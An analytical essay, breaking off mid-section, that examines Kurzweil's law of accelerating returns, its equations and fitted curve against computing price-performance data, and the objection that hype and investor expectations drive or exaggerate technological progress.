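# Accelerating returns and hype: the case for exponential technological progress and the objection that expectations drive it

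## What accelerating returns means and what the hype objection says

The argument for accelerating returns is that technology improves exponentially or faster because each generation of tools helps people build the next. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, and machinists use good lathes to make better ones. The best-known version of the argument is the law of accelerating returns, proposed by the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. He applies it to every evolutionary process and treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution.

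Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, compared with 100 if the rate stayed constant. One way to reach his figure is to count the first decade, at twice the 2001 rate, as 20 years of progress, the second, at four times the rate, as 40, and so on, which gives 20,460 over ten decades. If the rate rose smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the total would be about 14,800.

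The hype objection is that enthusiasm about the future partly explains what this argument credits to technology. Confident promises bring in money and attention, which critics say can speed up progress itself, move predicted dates earlier, or make a trend look stronger than it is. Sociologists of technology define an expectation as a publicly shared statement about a technology's future that people act on. An expectation may be sound. Hype means expectations that go beyond what the evidence supports, often because someone wants money, attention or support. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) similarly defines AI hype as claims about performance or capability that lack empirical or rigorous theoretical support.

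Kurzweil's model of tools that build better tools includes a second loop, in which people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Both sides can therefore agree that money affects the pace of progress. They disagree about whether existing results or promises of future ones attract the money.

### Five kinds of growth

Much of the dispute is about the shape of a curve, and five shapes come up often. Suppose a machine's performance starts at 100 units and at first rises at a rate of 10 units a year.

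Under linear growth, the machine gains the same amount every year, here 10 units. Under exponential growth, it gains a constant percentage, here 10% a year with continuous compounding, so its doubling time stays fixed at 6.9 years. Under double exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises exponentially, here from a starting rate of 10%. Under hyperbolic growth, the rate rises with the quantity, so a machine twice as good improves at twice the percentage rate. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, here year 10. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, slows at its midpoint and levels off at a ceiling, here 1,000 units.

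In the table, *t* is the number of years since the start, and exp(*x*) is the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*.

| Growth | Performance after *t* years | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 + 10*t* | 120 | 150 | 190 | 300 | 500 |
| S-curve | 1,000 / (1 + 9 exp(−*t*/9)) | 122 | 162 | 232 | 506 | 904 |
| Exponential | 100 exp(0.1*t*) | 122 | 165 | 246 | 739 | 5,460 |
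| Double exponential | 100 exp(exp(0.1*t*) − 1) | 125 | 191 | 430 | 59,500 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Hyperbolic | 100 / (1 − 0.1*t*) | 125 | 200 | 1,000 | none | none |

After two years, all five machines are between 120 and 125 units, and a measurement error of a few percent would hide the differences. The S-curve and the exponential are only 6% apart in year 9. By year 40, the S-curve has almost stopped growing, while the double exponential has reached a 26-digit number.

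Kurzweil argues that people underestimate technology because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. People who judge from recent experience extend a straight line into the future, a habit he calls the "intuitive linear" view. But a short early stretch of an S-curve also looks exponential, and a forecaster who extends it as an exponential will expect too much.

The curves are easier to tell apart by their successive doubling times than by their values. The exponential machine takes 6.9 years for each doubling. The linear one takes 10 years for its first, 20 for its second and 40 for its third. The hyperbolic machine takes 5 years, then 2.5, then 1.25, and the double exponential one takes 5.3, 3.4 and 2.6. On the S-curve, the first three doublings take 7.3, 8.8 and 16.1 years, and a fourth is impossible because it would exceed the ceiling. An observer therefore needs data over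 several doublings to identify the curve.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes three of the five curves with one formula. The speed of improvement is *kA^r*, where *A* is the level reached so far, *k* is a constant and *r* sets how strongly past progress speeds up further progress. Growth is linear when *r* = 0, exponential when *r* = 1 and hyperbolic when *r* is above 1. Double exponential growth, which is faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic, occurs when the speed is proportional to *A* times the logarithm of *A*. The S-curve needs an extra term that starts small and later cancels the growth.

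People who use hyperbolic models expect them to stop matching reality some time before the date when the formula reaches infinity, and find them useful for the period they do fit. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite machine. Kurzweil preferred the double exponential, partly because he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

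The idea of an approaching break in history is older than Kurzweil's law. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The term singularity, meaning a point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue, comes from that remark.

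The British statistician I. J. Good (1966) proposed a cause for accelerating progress in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, arguing that a machine cleverer than any human could design even cleverer machines. Many later works date the essay to 1965. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and held that existing models of the future would fail from then on.

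Kurzweil proposed the acceleration as a general law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The 2001 essay set out the law's two feedback loops and the claim of double exponential growth. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

These writers did not all mean the same thing by "singularity". Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine senses of the term, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the midpoint of an S-curve. The last is almost the opposite of Kurzweil's picture, because acceleration ends at that point. Evidence for steady exponential growth in computing therefore supports accelerating change, but it doesn't establish that a machine will redesign itself or that prediction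 will become impossible.

The hype objection appears early in the same literature. Vinge reports the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge answered by committing himself to the 2005–2030 window, so that "within thirty years" could not be pushed back indefinitely.

### How a forecast can fulfil itself

Part of the objection rests on a mechanism that the sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is an imaginary bank, the Last National, which in 1932 is solvent and can quickly turn much of its wealth into cash. A rumour spreads that it is failing. Depositors queue to take out their savings, the queues alarm other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. The rumour was false when it began, and people made it true by acting on it. Predicting the return of Halley's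 comet, by contrast, does not change its orbit.

Merton saw that the outcome in such cases is misleading evidence, because whoever spread the rumour can cite the closed bank as proof of having been right all along. He also mentioned the reverse, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the forecast fails. A warning of a shortage would be an example if it led factories to produce enough to prevent one.

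Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the process into three steps. Someone believes that a thing has a certain property, acts on the belief, and by acting gives the thing that property. The test is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. A teacher's faith in a pupil fulfils itself only if the pupil would have done worse under a teacher who expected less. If the pupil was simply gifted, the teacher predicted the result without causing it. If the teacher saw improvement where there was none, that is confirmation bias.

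The same three readings apply to technology forecasts. Computers may have improved as forecast because the forecast led people to invest money and effort in them, or because the forecasters understood the technology. Or computers may have improved less than enthusiasts think.

Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must fail to see that their own belief is producing the result, a condition Merton left implicit. Moore's law as a target for the chip industry fits this condition poorly, since companies that work to a shared schedule know they are helping to produce the result. Under a looser definition that suits technology better, a forecast is self-fulfilling whenever people who act on it help bring about what it predicts.

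Some beliefs are self-fulfilling only for a while. In a Ponzi scheme, money from new investors pays the promised returns to earlier ones, and those payments attract more investors until the inflow stops and the scheme collapses. Research spending differs in that it can leave behind working machines and knowledge even if the investors lose their money.

### Three forms of the hype objection

People who call technological progress "hype" may be making any of three claims. Someone who claims that expectations speed up progress accepts that progress is fast and disputes only the reason. The other two claims are that enthusiasm makes predicted dates too early and that it makes trends look stronger than they are. Both imply that someone has overstated the progress. A critic can hold all three, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. If hype raises enough money to speed up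 the work, a prediction that was too early when it was made may even come true.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), which draws on the sociology of expectations, describes how expectations can speed up progress. A promise about a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make the promise more likely to come true. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Because nobody has fixed what AGI is or when it will arrive, its promoters can keep investors interested for longer than ordinary hype would. According to the same paper, AGI has drawn the largest private funding round in history.

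That funding shows that money can follow promises. To show that promises speed up progress, critics must also show that past results alone would not have attracted the money, and that it bought faster improvement and not just higher salaries and duplicated work. We cannot observe what would have happened without the promises, but Biggs describes how economic historians handle the same difficulty with bank runs. They check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks predict its failure. If not, they suspect a self-fulfilling panic. A similar study of technology would look for spending that past performance does not explain, then check whether the pace of improvement changed. If expectations drive progress, progress should also slow when they collapse, which can be tested in an AI winter, a period when funding for and interest in AI fell after disappointed expectations.

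To test whether enthusiasm makes predicted dates too early, we can compare dated forecasts with their outcomes. I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. One miss proves little, since a careful forecaster with poor information can also be wrong. Critics would have to show that enthusiasts, or people with money at stake, err on the early side more than others who had the same facts, and they would also have to count the forecasts that were too late.

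To test the claim that enthusiasm makes a trend look stronger than it is, we have to examine the data, partly because the choice of scale affects how strong the trend looks. Researchers often rate chess programs in Elo points, and on that scale progress has been roughly linear. But Ord points out that Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are true, so an enthusiast and a sceptic can each choose the one that supports their view.

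The choice of curve matters too, as a dispute over AI shows. The evaluation group METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models. The S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. Its midpoint, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

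The comparison is biased toward the S-curve because METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons rather than to their raw values. Ge and colleagues themselves wrote that the data alone could not rule out either shape. Later measurements gave stronger evidence against the fitted S-curve. Its ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint, so it allowed only one more doubling after June 2025. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

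The early plateau did not come, but how well a time horizon measures general capability is still an open question. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examines this with new statistical models of METR's data. It also notes that METR's chart has convinced many people of AI's exponential advance, and presumably of future returns on investment in it. If so, the chart itself shapes expectations, and even an overstated trend line could attract money that brings later results closer to it. A good match between forecast and outcome would then not show whether the forecast reflected progress or helped cause it.

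## Kurzweil's model of tools that build better tools

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns says that better tools make the returns of an evolutionary process, such as speed or cost-effectiveness, grow exponentially. He adds that growing resources make the growth rate itself grow exponentially, and that each method eventually reaches its limits and another takes over.

One of Kurzweil's examples is computer design. In a conversation that Edge published, he recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and put them together with screwdrivers and wire. Fifty years later, a designer chose some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

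### Computing power and knowledge

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model of this process. In it, *V* is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to design and build them. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to computing power:

*V* = *C*₁*W*

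d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂*V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, where *k* = *C*₁*C*₂. The solution is

*W* = *W*₀ exp(*kt*)

where *W*₀ is the knowledge at the start. Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially at the rate *k*. If *k* is 0.35 a year, they double about every two years. Engineers with computers twice as good learn twice as fast, but they already know twice as much, so the percentage gain stays the same.

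### Adding growing spending

Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by their speed per $1,000. In his data, this measure grew faster than exponentially. By his reckoning, it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

To explain the shortening, he added spending on computing, *N*, and let it grow exponentially. The total computing available is the power that each dollar buys times the number of dollars, so knowledge now grows in proportion to both:

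d*W*/d*t* = *C*₂*NV*

If we measure spending in multiples of its starting level, then *N* = exp(*rt*), where *r* is the growth rate of spending. Dividing both sides by *W* gives the growth rate of knowledge:

(1/*W*) d*W*/d*t* = *k* exp(*rt*)

The growth rate starts at *k* and rises in step with spending. Adding up the growth from the start to time *t* gives

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*k*/*r*)(exp(*rt*) − 1)]

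This is double exponential growth. With *k* = 0.35 and spending rising by 5% a year, computing power at first doubles every two years. Spending takes 14 years to double, and by then computing power doubles every year. After another 14 years it doubles every six months.

In the essay, Kurzweil printed a different solution, (*C*₃^(*C*₆*t*))^(*C*₇*t*), which he mistakenly called a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals *C*₃ raised to a multiple of *t*². Its growth rate rises by the same amount each year, whereas a double exponential's growth rate rises by the same percentage each year. Sandberg repeated the mistake in his survey. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book, has the correct form.

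The mistake did not affect Kurzweil's predicted dates, because he took them from a separate curve, a true double exponential fitted to the data. A curve of the printed kind, matched to the fitted one in 1900 and 2000, would have reached the main milestones only about two years sooner.

### The fitted curve and its dates

The curve gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year:

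10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The first term of the exponent grows by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, from 6 in 1900 to 20.4 in 2000. Subtracting 11 from this term gives 10^-5 calculations per second for 1900 and 10^9.4 for 2000.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
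| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.91 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.88 years |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.66 years |

The growth rate itself rises slowly, by about 1.2% a year, and takes 57 years to double.

To turn the curve into dates for machine intelligence, Kurzweil estimated the capacity of the human brain. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that capacity around 2023, and one cent buys it around 2037. The capacity of ten billion brains, his figure for the human race, costs $1,000 around 2049 and one cent around 2059.

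*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* halves the brain estimate to 10¹⁶ but keeps the dates 2023, 2037 and 2049, because the curve is so steep that halving the target moves the date by less than a year. The appendix gives a higher figure of 10¹⁹, for simulating the nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection, which delays the $1,000 brain only until about 2031. Kurzweil could therefore argue that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, provided the curve is right. If growth were a steady 50% a year, a thousandfold increase would take 17 years instead of nine.

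The main text of the 2005 book predicts slower progress than its formula does. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* notes a passage predicting that $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, while the formula gives about 2026.

### What $1,000 buys

The research group Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, so $1,000 bought about 1.4 × 10¹⁵. Bit-operations are the number of calculations multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The measure includes bits because a chip can do more calculations per second with less precise numbers.

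Kurzweil's formula doesn't specify how precise the numbers in a calculation must be. The chart in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal places. AI developers have been moving to less precise formats, according to Epoch AI, and 16-bit and 8-bit numbers are now common. The table converts the bit-operations to both formats and compares the results with the 1.1 × 10¹⁷ on the curve.

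| Hardware at the end of 2025 | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Curve is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 1,260 |
| Average AI chip, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 630 |
| Best chip (Google's TPU v6e), 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 245 |

The averages match the curve's values for 2016 and 2017, and the best chip matches the curve's value for late 2018. The data make the hardware look better than it is, because they use peak speeds from specification sheets, leave out the rest of the server, and price Google's chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. But prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so if the essay's dollars are those of 2000, adjusting for inflation shrinks the gaps by almost half.

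Kurzweil's recent figures also fall well below his curve. In his TED talk *The Last 6 Decades of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) put a Google computer at 130 billion calculations per second per constant dollar and a new Nvidia chip at 500 billion. At those rates, $1,000 buys 1.3 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second with the Google computer and 5 × 10¹⁴ with the Nvidia chip. The curve gives 2.3 × 10¹⁶ for 2024, which is 180 times the first figure and 46 times the second.

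A defender could point out that, for the years from 2000 on, Kurzweil's 2001 essay counts calculations in neural-network connections, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary calculations. He equated this factor with about six years of progress. On the most generous reading, ordinary hardware therefore needs to reach only a hundredth of the curve. But AI chips already specialise in low-cost neural-network arithmetic, so this reading counts much of the same advantage twice. Even this reduced target is 2.5 to 13 times too high, and the best chip comes within about 30% of it only if we also correct for inflation.

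If computing power per dollar keeps growing at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measures, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second between about 2034 and 2038, depending on the chip and the numerical precision. Kurzweil predicted this for 2023.

### Whether the growth rate is rising

The curve doesn't fit the data because its growth rate keeps rising. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the curve rises by an average of 117% a year. Epoch AI found growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

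Earlier estimates are also close to 50% a year. In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2001) estimated average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. According to AI Impacts, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found in 2008 that the number of instructions per second a dollar buys grew tenfold every 5.6 years, or 51% a year. These studies used different machines and measures, so the match is rough, but together their estimates look much more like plain exponential growth than double exponential growth.

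Kurzweil's curve averages 51% growth a year over the same years as Nordhaus's figure, so the two agree about how much computers improved after 1940. But Nordhaus found perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War and a sharp break around the war, while Kurzweil's curve rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940. A forecaster who fits one smooth curve across a sudden jump will see an upward bend and extend it, even if growth has been steady since the jump.

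In 2024, Kurzweil described the chart as a straight line. On a scale where each step multiplies the value by the same amount, a straight line means plain exponential growth. His figures for 1939 and 2024 give an average doubling time of 1.5 years.

### Whether knowledge keeps pace with computing power

The assumptions behind the two equations should be tested separately. Kurzweil calls it conservative to assume that computing power is proportional to knowledge, because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If one invention doubles a computer's speed and another doubles it again, the computer runs four times as fast.

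In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) considered a model in which each addition to knowledge (*W*) multiplies computing power (*V*), so that *V* = exp(*W*). If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace without help from computers, then *W* = *t* and *V* = exp(*t*), an ordinary exponential. Under this assumption, steady human work can produce an exponential trend in computing, so the trend alone doesn't show that better computers are speeding up the design of the next ones.

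If computers do all the work of adding to knowledge in this version, computing power reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec thought this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and found that the infinity disappeared only when computing power was proportional to knowledge, as in Kurzweil's first equation. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that if knowledge grows at a speed proportional to *W* to the power 1.1, it still reaches infinity, in ten times the period it would take to multiply by *e* at its initial growth rate. Kurzweil's exponential therefore depends on an exponent of exactly 1, and his equations give no reason for that value.

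The exponent could also be below 1. *Re: Hans Moravec* (Hanson, 1999) quotes the programmer Hal Finney, who doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating ever more computers and people.

Kurzweil's equations also leave out the people who design computers. In the equations, if there were no computers, *V* would be zero and nobody would learn how to build one. Yet by his own account engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, and his curve starts in 1900. For roughly the first half of the data, computers could have contributed little to their own improvement. The break that Nordhaus found came before engineers had much help from computers, so the switch to electronic components is a likelier cause than the model's feedback loop.

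A bigger problem is that, at a realistic growth rate of spending, the model with spending would bend upward far more sharply than Kurzweil's fitted curve, although both are double exponentials. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is *kN*, so it doubles whenever spending doubles. The growth rate of the fitted curve rises only 3.4-fold in a century, so for the model to produce that curve, spending on computing must also have risen only 3.4-fold. But *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts the resources for computing at about $1 trillion a year in 2005, which would mean that the world spent nearly $300 billion in 1905, when computing meant mechanical calculators and punched-card tabulators.

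AI chip prices show the same mismatch. In Epoch AI's data, spending rose about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Price-performance grew by an average of 49% a year over those three years, about the same rate as over the longer period from Nvidia's P100 chip of 2016 to its GB300 of 2025. The GB300 delivers 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100. Some acceleration may still come, because new knowledge takes years to reach a product and AI chips are only part of all computing, but a 16-fold rise in the growth rate would be hard to miss.

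One way to repair the model is to let spending raise the growth rate less than proportionally. For example, if spending on computing grew by 10% a year over the century, Kurzweil's fitted curve would imply that each doubling of spending raised the growth rate by only about 9%. Each step of progress would then have taken much more money than the one before, which is a form of falling research productivity.

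### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil gets the essay's best-known number, the 20,000 years of progress, from his separate claim that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, not from this model.

Two of his other figures suggest that he applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade rather than letting the rate rise continuously. He writes that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years. At end-of-decade rates, the first two decades bring 60 years of progress, and five years at eight times the original rate bring the remaining 40, for a total of exactly 25 calendar years. With a continuously rising rate, it takes 30. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) equates the twentieth century with about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. End-of-decade rates also give 20, while a continuous rise gives 14. Under either method, the twenty-first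 century brings about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings are a factor of 1,024.

The book adds that the next 20 years' worth of progress would take 14 years, and the 20 after that only seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Bess objects that the pattern soon becomes absurd if taken literally. If each interval were half the last, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, each successive 20 years' worth takes about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, so the intervals shrink more and more slowly and progress stays finite. Bess's objection applies to repeated halving, which Kurzweil's claim doesn't need.

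It is harder to say what doubles, because a rate of progress needs a unit and Kurzweil's examples use several. Sometimes he measures how often paradigms change, and sometimes how long an invention takes to spread, as when he contrasts the printing press, which took about a century, with the mobile phone, which took a few years. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, says that evolution increases "order", by which he means how well information fits a purpose. But the purpose of a living thing is to survive, while the purpose of a program that trades shares is to make money. Without a common unit, we can't add the two kinds of order or say that one decade brought twice as much order as another.

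Progress in computing does have a unit, but using it gives a very different total for the century. In the model, the speed of progress is d*W*/d*t*, the rate at which knowledge about computing grows, and it increases as fast as computing power does. In 2001, Kurzweil said computing power was doubling every year. If the speed of progress had kept doubling every year too, the century would contain about 10³⁰ years of progress instead of 20,000. So knowledge about computing cannot be what doubles every decade.

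The evidence for the ten-year doubling is not strong either. Sandberg traces it to a list of evolutionary turning points that the physicist Theodore Modis compiled. Modis thought an S-curve fitted them best, while Kurzweil plotted the same points and saw accelerating growth. Critics questioned Kurzweil's method and whether the points were independent. Modis's paper also came out in 2002, after the essay had stated the doubling.

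### Whether hardware stands for capability

Kurzweil thinks a computer would need more than the brain's processing power to think like a person. He calls hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expects software to come mainly from scanning the brain and copying its methods. According to AI Impacts, he expects the software to arrive in time because, he says, the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases double each year, so understanding of the brain should grow exponentially too. The growth in computing power is not evidence for this second forecast. The makers of language models took another route and trained neural networks on text.

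His definition of computing power also doesn't clearly separate hardware from software. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* lists the fast Fourier transform, an efficient algorithm for analysing signals, among the innovations that multiply *V*. But *V* is the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. A better algorithm reduces the number of calculations a job needs without increasing how many the machine can do per second.

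The difference is large in today's AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has been falling five- to tenfold a year. It attributes the fall to better algorithms and economic forces as well as better hardware. Over three years, that rate makes the same score 125 to 1,000 times cheaper, while Epoch AI's rate makes hardware about 3.3 times cheaper. Kurzweil overestimated how fast chips would improve, but a critic who looks only at chips will underestimate how fast AI has been getting cheaper.

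The same paper warns that much of the progress on advanced tests came from models that cost more to run. Record scores can therefore rise partly because developers spend more on each answer. A chart of these scores combines the effects of better technology and higher spending, as Kurzweil's equation does.

### Where the money comes from

*N* is an amount of money, so the equation already includes the effect of spending that the hype objection describes. Kurzweil is open about this, and writes in his 2005 book that the law is "fundamentally an economic theory" (quoted in TCS Daily, 2005).

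His equation does not fully match his words, however. In words, people spend more because the technology has become more cost-effective, so success brings in money. In the equation, spending grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to the technology. Sandberg asks why spending should not depend on knowledge, and the answer matters because any such dependence changes the kind of growth. If spending rises in proportion to *W* to some power *a*, the equation becomes

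d*W*/d*t* = *kW*^(1 + *a*)

This is hyperbolic growth. With *k* = 0.35 a year, *a* = 0.1 and *W* starting at 1, knowledge reaches infinity after 29 years. Kurzweil rejects models that reach infinity, but the feedback from success to spending that he describes in words would have that result.

The 2005 appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, also derives a double exponential without a term for money. It argues that a network of *n* users is worth about *n* times the logarithm of *n*, and adds a similar term to the growth of knowledge. A good fit to a double exponential would therefore not show that rising spending caused the acceleration.

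The equation also doesn't explain the spending. Investors may have seen that computers were getting better, or the whole economy may have grown, as Kurzweil suggests. Investors may also have believed promises. All three produce the same *N* and therefore the same curve for computing power, so a chart of price-performance cannot show which explanation is right.

In his 2024 talk, Kurzweil said that nobody was steering computers along his trend line, because for the first 40 years nobody knew the line existed. If he is right, the hype objection fails for those years in one version, which holds that people produced the trend by aiming at it. But people could still have paid for better computers because they expected the machines to be worth the money, even if they had never heard of a trend.

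The model also gives a rough estimate of how much bold promises could increase computing power. Suppose computing power is doubling every two years, and such promises then double spending for four years. In Kurzweil's equation the growth rate also doubles, so computing power doubles four times in that period instead of twice. When investors lose faith and spending returns to its old level, growth slows again, but computers remain four times as powerful as they would have been. If each doubling of spending raises the growth rate by only 9%, as in the example of 10% annual growth in spending, the lasting gain in computing power is about 13%.

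## Whether new technologies can keep replacing exhausted ones

Kurzweil's equations set no upper limit on growth, although every physical technology has one. Rabbits that reach a new habitat multiply exponentially until food and space run out, and critics expect computing to reach similar limits. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology. In his account, each paradigm, or method of doing a job, follows an S-curve. As it nears its limits, another paradigm takes over, and progress across the whole series remains exponential.

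### Five paradigms of computing

Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing so far. The first was the electromechanical calculator, which the US Census used in 1890. The second was the machine built from relays (electrically operated switches), which British codebreakers used in the Second World War. The third was the vacuum tube computer, which CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. The fourth was the computer built from single transistors, which was used in the first space launches. The fifth is the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip.

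Moore's law describes only the last of these technologies. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be a few atoms wide, and expected three-dimensional circuits to take over. He thinks new technologies can keep replacing old ones because the process depends on better tools and new ideas, which don't run out as food does. He estimates that the limits of matter and energy will not stop it this century.

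The three-dimensional successor to integrated circuits has only partly arrived. Manufacturers stack memory chips in layers, but the AI chips that Epoch AI tracks are still integrated circuits. Their price-performance has kept rising, so growth has not yet depended on a sixth paradigm.

Four replacements are a short record for predicting a fifth. That record can be checked against *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, for which Nordhaus (2007) gathered his own data on 253 devices and estimated growth separately for each decade after 1945. The table converts his logarithmic rates to ordinary percentages.

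| Period | Growth in computing power per dollar, per year | Main components |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | Vacuum tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | Transistors |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | Transistors, then microprocessors |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | Microprocessors |

New components sustained the fast growth that began around the Second World War through two changes, from tubes to transistors and from transistors to microprocessors. This supports Kurzweil's main claim. But the new components don't explain the pace of growth. Neither change sped it up at once, and the slowest decade came soon after the first microprocessor appeared in 1971. The fastest decade came when microprocessors were already well established.

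### The dispute over the computing data

The Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the law had never been valid, and complained that people kept changing what it meant. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, wrote that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and forecast a doubling every two years. Others later applied the law to processor power, and then to computing power at a fixed cost, with a doubling time of 18 months. Tuomi argued that so many versions let the law's supporters pick whichever data agree with it.

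Kurzweil answered by comparing two computers he had used. One at MIT in 1967 ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars, while one he had bought recently ran a billion and cost $2,000. If the first cost $3 million, performance per dollar had risen six-million-fold in about 35 years, doubling about every year and a half.

Comparing two machines shows how much computers improved, but not the shape of the curve between them. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, attributes the dispute between Tuomi and Kurzweil to their different uses of the word "exponential". Tuomi meant growth at a constant percentage rate, and never said that progress was linear. Kurzweil used the word much more loosely. He was right that computers had improved enormously, but Tuomi was right that the growth was not exponential in the strict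 sense, because its rate varied between 24% and 110%.

Rieber also found that several trends had slowed or stopped. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004 and fell well short of a projection that Kurzweil published in 2005. The capacity of memory chips had quadrupled every three years for two decades, but only doubled between 2006 and 2010. Chip makers got around the limit on clock speed by putting several processors on one chip, and computations per dollar continued to grow exponentially. This is a small-scale example of Kurzweil's replacement process. It is also a reason to choose the measure in advance, because someone choosing afterwards could pick a trend that continued or one that stopped.

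### S-curves inside a larger S-curve

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis accepts that one S-curve can follow another. He argues that this cannot continue forever, because the small curves together trace a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

His argument starts from the logistic equation. If *X* is the level reached so far and *M* the ceiling, growth is proportional both to what has grown already and to the share that remains:

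d*X*/d*t* = α*X*(1 − *X*/*M*)

*X* = *M* / (1 + exp(−α(*t* − *t*₀)))

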